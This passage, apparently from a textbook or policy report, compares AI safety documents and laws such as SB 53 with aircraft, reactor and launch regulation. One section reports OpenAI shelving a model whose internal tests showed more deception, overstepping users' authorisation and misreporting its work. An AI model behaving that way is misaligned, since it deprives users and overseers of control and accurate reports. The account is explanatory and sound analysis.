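The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash, but it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the EU and Canada had already done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. The power to withdraw permission protects the public only if the regulator is willing to use it, and using it becomes harder once customers depend on the product.

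Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee replied that if a compliant aircraft type could crash twice in five months, the regulations must be defective. That inference is fair for the engineering rules but less convincing for pilot training, where the FAA based its decision on information that Boeing knew to be incomplete.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but limited it. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf on airliners. Except for routine tasks, it may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to those features. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how any system that can change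 the flight path without a command from the crew works. The Act also bars managers from interfering with employees doing the FAA's work.

These rules address what went wrong with MCAS, but the FAA still has to trust the manufacturer's records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that factory workers had removed the panel and refitted it without four bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the removal. The FAA had issued this aircraft's airworthiness certificate itself, because it had stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in 2019, but it had no record of the removal to check. The Justice Department later described false entries in build records at Boeing's 787 factory too.

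The FAA responded to the blowout by barring Boeing from increasing MAX production. In September 2025 it allowed the company to resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA can therefore tighten or relax its control over a factory without withdrawing approval of the design.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's Evaluation Group, and at the same time agreed to defer the prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion. According to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), most of the money went to airlines that had bought the 737 Max, and less than a tenth was a criminal penalty.

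The department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, which Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that December. In May 2025 they signed a second agreement, under which the department would drop the charge.

| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
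| Fund for victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Payments to airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Boeing's spending on compliance, quality and safety | No set amount | At least $455 million |
| Total | About $2.5 billion | About $1.1 billion |

The two penalties totalled $487.2 million, the most the law allowed. Boeing must spend the $455 million on its own operations, so describing the whole $1.1 billion as a fine is misleading.

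O'Connor dismissed the case on November 6, 2025, although he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reported. He had ruled in 2022 that relatives of the dead counted as victims of Boeing's crime, which gave them a right to be heard but no power to make the government prosecute. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had respected the relatives' rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing has admitted the facts but has not been convicted, and the department can revive the charge if the company breaks the second agreement. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only person prosecutors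 had charged, a former Boeing chief technical pilot.

### The families' lawsuits

The families also sued Boeing for damages. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing at first argued it was immune because the FAA had certified the aircraft. Boeing later admitted liability for compensatory damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Boeing CEOs Dodge Negligence Claims Over 737 Max Crash* (2025), so juries have only had to decide how much it owes.

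The immunity argument was weak anyway, because Congress has not written a preemption clause for aircraft designs like the one that protected the device maker in *Riegel*. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), another federal appeals court held that FAA approval of a design does not generally override state product liability law.

Boeing has settled nearly all of the claims. The first verdict came in November 2025, when a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg. Interest raised that to about $35.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim's Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025). In May 2026, another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24 and on her way to her first major assignment for a nonprofit when she died (Fortune, 2026). A third jury awarded $29 million to a UN engineer's family in August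 2026. Boeing told investors in a filing that fewer than five families' lawsuits were still pending in July 2026, according to News Central TV's *Chicago Jury Awards $29 Million for Boeing Crash*.

The two funds in the criminal agreements average about $2.7 million for each person killed. The three juries awarded roughly ten to eighteen times as much. Families who accept money from the 2025 fund can still sue.

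### Suing the regulator

Victims have a much weaker claim against the FAA. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for negligence, but it excludes "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that require officials to use policy judgement. Two Supreme Court cases show how this exclusion applies to safety regulators.

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a 1973 fire on a Boeing 707 approaching Paris. The fire started in a lavatory waste bin, smoke filled the cabin, and 123 people died. Federal rules required the bin to contain a fire. Varig argued that officials had negligently certified the aircraft without properly checking that the bin met this requirement.

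The Court ruled unanimously for the government. It held that the officials' decision to check only samples of manufacturers' work was a judgement about how to use limited staff and money. The exclusion also protected the employees who decided what to inspect under that policy. The Points Guy, a travel site, quotes the Court as calling such choices "discretionary regulatory authority of the most basic kind". Boeing still had the duty to make the aircraft comply.

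In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby named Kevan Berkovitz had caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the regulations required, and that officials had later released a batch that failed to meet safety standards. The Court, again unanimous, let the claims go ahead. If a statute, regulation or policy specifies exactly what officials must do, they have no discretion to disobey it. Where officials have a choice, the exclusion protects only choices based on considerations of public policy.

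A victim who complains that a regulator should have looked harder will probably lose under *Varig*, but one who can point to a mandatory step that the regulator skipped may win under *Berkovitz* if they also prove negligence and causation. The FAA's decision to delegate work on the MAX looks much more like the policy in *Varig*. The Points Guy quotes a lawyer who thinks the families might have relied on a 2005 appeals ruling that the government may not "abdicate" its responsibility altogether, but abdication would be hard to show when FAA staff reviewed much of the aircraft.

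The 2020 Act may help victims of a future crash. It forbids the FAA to delegate certain findings before reviewing the assumptions behind them, so a family could argue that an official who skipped the review broke a mandatory rule. The crash would probably have to happen in the United States, because the Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the mistake in Washington. It would therefore probably cover the deaths on the two MAX flights, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

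Mark Dombroff, who defended the FAA in the *Varig* litigation, argues that without this protection, judges would second-guess regulators' policy decisions and "wreak chaos in the system". Fear of lawsuits could also make officials refuse good products. But the protection also means that a careless regulator seldom pays damages for its mistakes. If the FDA cleared the triage tool based on a poor comparison with an older device, the patient would be unlikely to recover any of the $10 million from the government.

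### Licensing a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibits operating a commercial reactor without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. The traditional process has two stages. A company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary analysis of the site, the design and possible accidents. NRC staff review the application and the plant's environmental effects, an independent committee of experts advises on safety, and the NRC holds a hearing. As construction nears its end, the company submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence.

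Investors dislike this process because they may pay for a reactor that never gets permission to run. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor, often using a design that the NRC has already certified. The company still cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the criteria in the licence. In May 2025 the US president ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules so that it decides on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

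An initial operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. The agency stations inspectors at each operating plant and can amend, suspend or revoke the licence. The operator may make some changes without asking first, if they do not raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally or fail other tests in the rules. The FDA's predetermined plans for AI devices allow changes the company described in advance, whereas the nuclear rule applies a general test to any change. The nuclear approach is more flexible, but it relies on engineers to predict a change's effects, which would often be difficult for a vendor replacing the model inside a triage tool.

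### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor owner must also arrange compensation for the public before any accident. The Act limits how much the industry has to pay. Congress has extended it to the end of 2065.

Under the figures in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, the owner of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor. There are 95 reactors in the scheme, comprising 94 that operate and one closed unit in California that still participates. The total available is therefore:

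Site cover + (number of reactors × maximum contribution)

= $500 million + (95 × $158 million)

= about $15.5 billion

The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the same total. If claims exceed it, the NRC can collect a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, raising the total to about $16.3 billion. Published figures for the cap may differ depending on whether they include this surcharge.

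The first layer is fairly cheap. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the cover. Owners pay nothing for the second layer until there is an accident, and then pay their contributions in annual instalments. If both layers run out, Congress must consider whether to provide more, but the Act does not guarantee victims a particular sum.

The scheme paid out quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private insurance then available. No American accident has required payments from the second layer.

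Critics call the cap a subsidy because the owners do not have to pay for the worst accidents, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The NRC says the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. Taxpayers bear losses above the cap if Congress steps in; otherwise, victims do. Victims cannot easily protect themselves, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the American cap.

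Defenders reply that reactor owners, not taxpayers, fund all the compensation below the cap. They add that the scheme guarantees victims far more money than they could expect from one bankrupt company, since a company can in practice pay only what it owns. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, puts the cover for large reactors at about $16.1 billion per incident. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy probably came to less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

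The cap is a subsidy, as critics say, because it spares owners from paying for some of the harm their plants might cause. But defenders have a good argument that most victims are better off with the scheme than with unlimited claims against a single owner. Any estimate of the subsidy's size is uncertain because it depends on the probability of an extremely rare accident.

Sharing the cost also gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' reactors. Some proposals for compulsory AI insurance would copy this cost sharing.

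The licence does not by itself excuse an operator from liability. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a state jury from awarding punitive damages over plutonium contamination. But several federal appeals courts have since treated federal radiation limits as the standard of care, which makes it very hard to win a claim against an operator that stayed within them.

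### Insurance set launch by launch

A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States needs a licence from the FAA. The agency examines the danger to the public and to property, but does not certify that the rocket will reach orbit or that it is safe for the people on board.

The FAA also calculates the launch's maximum probable loss, the largest loss it considers realistic. For injuries and damage to the public, it disregards losses with less than about a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The company must then buy insurance or show that it has enough money to cover the calculated amount, up to $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. Under an arrangement dating from 1988, the government pays claims above the insured amount, up to a further limit, if Congress appropriates the money.

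The Price-Anderson Act requires almost every large nuclear plant to carry the same amount of site insurance, whereas the amount a launch company must carry depends on its rocket, route and launch site. Varying the amount this way is fairer to a company whose launches pose little danger, but it requires a credible estimate of the possible damage. Engineers can make one by modelling where debris would fall and how many people are underneath.

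### The five questions for aircraft, reactors and launches

| Question | Aircraft certificates | Reactor licence | Launch licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the activity unlawful without a yes? | Yes, for the design, production approval and each aircraft's operation | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides, on whose evidence? | The FAA and the manufacturer's authorised staff, on the manufacturer's tests and records | The NRC, on the applicant's safety analysis and its own review | The FAA, on the applicant's safety analysis |
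| Can the yes be conditioned or withdrawn? | Yes, through directives, production limits, suspension and grounding | Yes, through licence conditions, shutdown orders and revocation | Yes, through licence conditions, suspension and revocation |
| What sanction follows a breach, and who may seek it? | Fines or prosecution, by the federal government | The same, though anyone may petition the NRC to act | Mainly fines, by the federal government |
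| Who pays for harm, and does the permission change that? | The manufacturer or airline can owe damages; the certificate rarely bars a claim | The site's insurer pays first, then all reactor owners, up to a cap | The company's insurer pays first, then possibly the government |

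## Reading a model card, system card or safety framework

A developer can usually rewrite or abandon its own safety documents without anyone's permission. But regulators, investors and customers can sometimes sue over misleading statements in them. These suits are much more likely to succeed if the developer gave a false account of tests it had already run than if it broke a promise about future models.

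### From model cards to safety frameworks

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card as a page or two showing, among other things, how well a model worked for different groups of people, such as the old and the young. One example was for a program that detected smiles in photographs.

General-purpose models are hard to describe in two pages, because nobody can list everything people will use them for. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card of about 60 pages. The card described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous answers from the model and the safeguards OpenAI had added.

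Model cards and system cards describe an existing model, whereas a safety framework also covers models the company has yet to build. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

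California, New York and the EU now require some developers to publish a framework, and both OpenAI and Anthropic keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which may go beyond the law and use different definitions of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy. To judge whether a promise binds the company, a reader can start by checking which document it comes from.

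### Description, judgement, promise and reservation

Most sentences in these documents fall into four kinds. A description states a fact about the model or its tests. A judgement gives the company's opinion of those facts, such as that a risk is low. A promise concerns what the company will do. A reservation limits any of the other three.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, begins by describing the two products as configurations of one model, which Anthropic is releasing with different levels of safeguards. An outsider with access to both could test whether that is true.

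The next statement, that the model "advances the frontier" in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, is a judgement that depends on which tests one counts and which rivals one compares it with.

Anthropic then writes that Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This is a description, and a single successful misuse might contradict "prevent". But "certain" is a reservation, because if someone did get dangerous help from the model, Anthropic could reply that it had never claimed to block that task. A reader has to find out which tasks the company tested before giving the sentence much weight.

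Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for the next version, that Fable's "strong" safeguards allow it to make the model available to all users. The seller makes this decision itself, whereas a new drug would need FDA approval.

The safety framework contains the clearest promises and some of the broadest reservations. The table sorts examples from the September card and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

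| What Anthropic wrote | Kind | What would show it to be false or broken |
|---|---|---|
| It is releasing one model in two forms with different safeguards | Description | Evidence that the safeguards are the same |
| The model "advances the frontier" in coding | Judgement | Evidence that Anthropic did not believe it, or left out results that pointed the other way |
| It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | Promise | Six months without a report |
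| Its published safety goals are not "hard commitments" | Reservation | Nothing, because it only limits the promises around it |

Even the descriptions can change after release. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected the HealthBench scores in its system card for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. HealthBench tests how well models answer health questions. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers or users did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections dated two days after the card. Both companies deserve credit for listing their changes, but a vendor that chose GPT-6 Astra for the triage tool because of its HealthBench scores would need a dated copy of the card to prove what it had relied on.

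### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

A developer can delete conditions it wrote for itself, which a drug company cannot do with the conditions of its FDA approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

The most important change came in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not put those measures in place. Version 3.0 removed that language. It also changed a demanding security standard, designed to stop hostile states from stealing a model, from a commitment into an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

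Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The company added that governments had been slow to act and that no developer could meet the strictest requirements alone. Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic fears that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research.

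Williams and Freund, on the blog of the research group GovAI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, that would have broken a well-known pledge. Now the company could publish a report admitting that the risk was too high and release the model anyway, which would probably attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has given up hard commitments in favour of "reasonable-to-us arguments", though he credits the company for admitting it openly.

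The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would require expensive safeguards or even a pause.

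On balance, they came to view the new policy more favourably. Its Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and must explain why the company decided to go ahead. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

The argument for honesty is good, because a promise a company does not expect to keep can lull the public and governments into doing less. But many people had taken the old pledge to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Those people had no remedy when the pledge changed, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy without anyone's consent.

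OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly provides that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to AINews. One company releasing such a system could therefore give several others a reason to lower their standards.

### OpenAI holds back a model

Companies can also restrain themselves when no law requires it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what work it had done. Internal tests found more deception than in the earlier model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model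 After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond a request without asking for further directions.

No authorisation law required this decision, which meant that OpenAI would not put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex as it had expected. The company confirmed the cancellation shortly before its developer conference. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28.

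The case is good evidence that internal tests can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that the public can rely on them. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and it confirmed its decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The company's commercial interests also partly favoured the decision, because customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. A case in which customers badly wanted the model and its dangers fell on other people would be more revealing.

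On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this standard "aspirational" and has reservations about whether it can meet it yet.

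### How companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One commitment was to have people attack the company's models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. It became three indicators, covering internal tests, external tests and the range of risks tested. For each indicator, a company scored one point if its own publications by the end of 2024 showed that it had complied, and zero otherwise.

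The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The six top scorers, each with at least 60%, were all among the first seven companies to sign, in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed alone in July 2024. The top six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so their scores may reflect their size and their focus on advanced models more than the date they signed.

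Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories also mostly do not develop their own models. Nor does a high score prove that the commitments changed what a company did, because it may have done the same things without signing. The study does show that the public could not confirm nearly half of what these companies had promised. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no system for checking them.

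Later evidence is no more reassuring. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. Time reported that sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an AI summit in Seoul, while Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which shared some researchers with the White House study, found that the average openness score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. This suggests that public pledges had not produced steady improvement, though it does not prove that each company became more secretive, because the index had changed its questions and its mix of companies.

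### Suing over a voluntary statement

No law makes a company keep every promise it publishes, but several American laws penalise misleading statements. The table lists the main ones.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who can sue | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-deception law | A statement likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to them; private claimants usually need a loss too | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in most states, customers | Court orders and some penalties for governments; refunds or damages for customers |
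| Securities law: share offerings | An important false or misleading statement in the offering documents | Investors who can trace their shares to that offering | The fall in the shares' value, measured from no more than the offer price |
| Securities law: fraud | An important false statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that caused investors a loss | Investors who traded the shares; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which need not prove a loss | Investors' losses; penalties for the SEC |
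| Reliance by a customer | A specific false statement or broken promise, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss | The customer it was meant to guide | Usually the money lost by relying on it |

The FTC has already used consumer-deception law to enforce another kind of voluntary document, the privacy policy. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and obtained an order against the company in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, but it often cannot obtain large sums for a first offence. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the quickest route the FTC had used to win refunds for consumers.

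A 2024 case in Texas resembles the triage example. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a penalty, agreeing to disclose more about its measurements and the product's risks. If a developer published an equally precise medical score for its model, it would be easier to challenge in this way than a general statement that the developer takes safety seriously.

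A statement can give rise to a deception claim even if it does not appear in an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court allowed a claim over letters and press releases in which Nike had defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Marc Kasky, the activist who sued, had not lost any money. California voters changed the law in 2004, and a private claimant there must now have lost money or property because of the deception, so someone who is only alarmed by a broken safety pledge would have no claim.

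Securities law becomes more important once a company sells shares to the public. Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to do so on October 26, 2026. If the final offering documents contained a false account of its safety tests, people who bought the shares could sue without proving that the company intended to mislead them. They would need to show that the false statement mattered to a reasonable investor, and Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused the shares to fall. According to Fortune, the filing gives public shareholders almost no control over the company, so a lawsuit may be one of their few means of redress besides selling their shares.

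A statement of opinion is harder to challenge in court than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in offering documents is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. If a developer told investors it considered a model's risk low but omitted a serious test result that pointed the other way, the investors could sue over the omission even if the developer's executives believed what they wrote.

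Reservations do not always protect a company either. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over a warning that privacy failures might hurt its business, when it had already discovered one and not disclosed it. A developer that warns investors its safeguards "may" fail could face the same argument if those safeguards have already failed.

Investors find it hardest to sue over broad aspirations and promises. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that Hewlett-Packard's shareholders could not sue over its code of ethics after the chief executive broke it, because such codes express aspirations. By contrast, after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors in the mining company Massey Energy alleged that it had published false accident rates, and the case settled for $265 million. A promise is generally fraudulent only if the company did not intend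 to keep it when the promise was made. Eight months before its filing, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so people who buy its shares now would struggle to claim that the old pledge misled them.

The SEC can act as well. In 2022 Boeing paid it $200 million to settle charges over statements about the 737 MAX, without admitting or denying the charges. After the first crash, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC alleged that Boeing already knew its flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem. The FAA's approval of the aircraft did not protect Boeing from charges over its statements.

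A customer such as the triage vendor has a different kind of claim. It might argue that a published medical score was part of its bargain with the developer, or that the developer had carelessly given it false information to guide a business decision. It would have to prove that it reasonably relied on the score and would have chosen differently had the score been correct. If it succeeded, it might recover the cost of replacing the model, and perhaps part of what it had paid the patient. A prominent correction would weaken any claim by a vendor that signed up afterwards. A warning against medical use, or a disclaimer in the developer's terms, might defeat the claim. The patient probably never saw the card and so could not easily sue on this basis.

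### Do voluntary commitments already have enforcement?

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through injury law. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. In 1932, for example, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio, although tugs commonly went without one. Kierans and colleagues reason that a court could use a voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, when deciding what a careful developer would have done.

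They are right that voluntary documents can matter legally. But the tugboat's owner had not promised to carry a radio, so the case shows only that a court may demand more than an industry's usual practice. It does not show that a court can make a company follow its own policy. Negligence law also requires an injured claimant. Nobody could point to an injury from Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, so nobody could have used negligence law to reverse it. A voluntary document may help someone win damages after a disaster, but that is much weaker than a power to make the company follow it beforehand.

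### The incentive to promise less

If a company can lose a lawsuit over a promise, its lawyers have a reason to make the promise vaguer or remove it. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments precise enough for outsiders to check, but a claimant in court needs the same precision. Saying nothing is often safer still. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main securities-fraud rule, only over a statement that the omission made misleading. A company that discloses only part of a dangerous test result may therefore face more legal risk than one that discloses nothing.

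Anthropic calls its new safety goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and presents this as a way to be open about ambitious plans. Its announcement does not mention liability, but a company worried about lawsuits would choose much the same wording.

Kierans and colleagues reply that good records can reduce a company's liability by proving that it took care. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this for the nuclear industry. The comparison is imperfect, because a reactor owner has to satisfy a regulator and buy insurance before it can operate. Most AI developers have to do neither, so they have less to gain from thorough records.

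Another reply is to protect honest forecasts. In 1995 Congress shielded many forward-looking statements by public companies from investors' lawsuits, if the companies included meaningful warnings. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology firms issued more forecasts in the year after the law passed. That supports the idea that fear of liability had kept some of them quiet, although a booming stock market may also have made them more willing to issue forecasts. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, where investors know least about the company.

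Customers can press developers to disclose more. A hospital may refuse to buy a tool without knowing how the underlying model performed in medical tests. This pressure should work fairly well for product descriptions but will work less well for promises about catastrophic risks, since most of the people at risk are not customers.

The loss from fewer promises may also be small if companies would not have kept them. But the threat of liability can discourage sincere promises as well as empty ones, and an outsider cannot easily tell which kind a company has dropped. The most direct remedy is to make disclosure compulsory, so that saying nothing is no longer the safest course. Even then, a developer that writes its own framework can choose how much to promise.

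## Checking whether a law penalises breach of the developer's own documents

Some laws now make the largest AI developers publish safety documents and follow them. California's has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. A developer can still release a model without asking for permission. In California, the developer writes most of the rules it must obey, and the penalty for each breach is at most $1 million. The EU sets more of the rules itself and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

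### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law doesn't cover the triage vendor or the hospital because neither trained the model.

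A large developer must publish a safety framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects, so a developer with weak safeguards complies if it describes them accurately and keeps to them. The developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

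The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A triage tool that misses one patient falls far below this threshold.

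When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report giving the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Nobody reviews the report beforehand, so a developer can publish it and release the model at the same time. Large developers also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

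A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the same office. The National Law Review notes that the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

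Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or does not "comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last ground makes a company's own policy legally binding. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the section does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Employees have a separate right to sue over retaliation for reporting certain risks or violations.

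According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers responded to the bill's opponents by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

### The attack that nobody had to report

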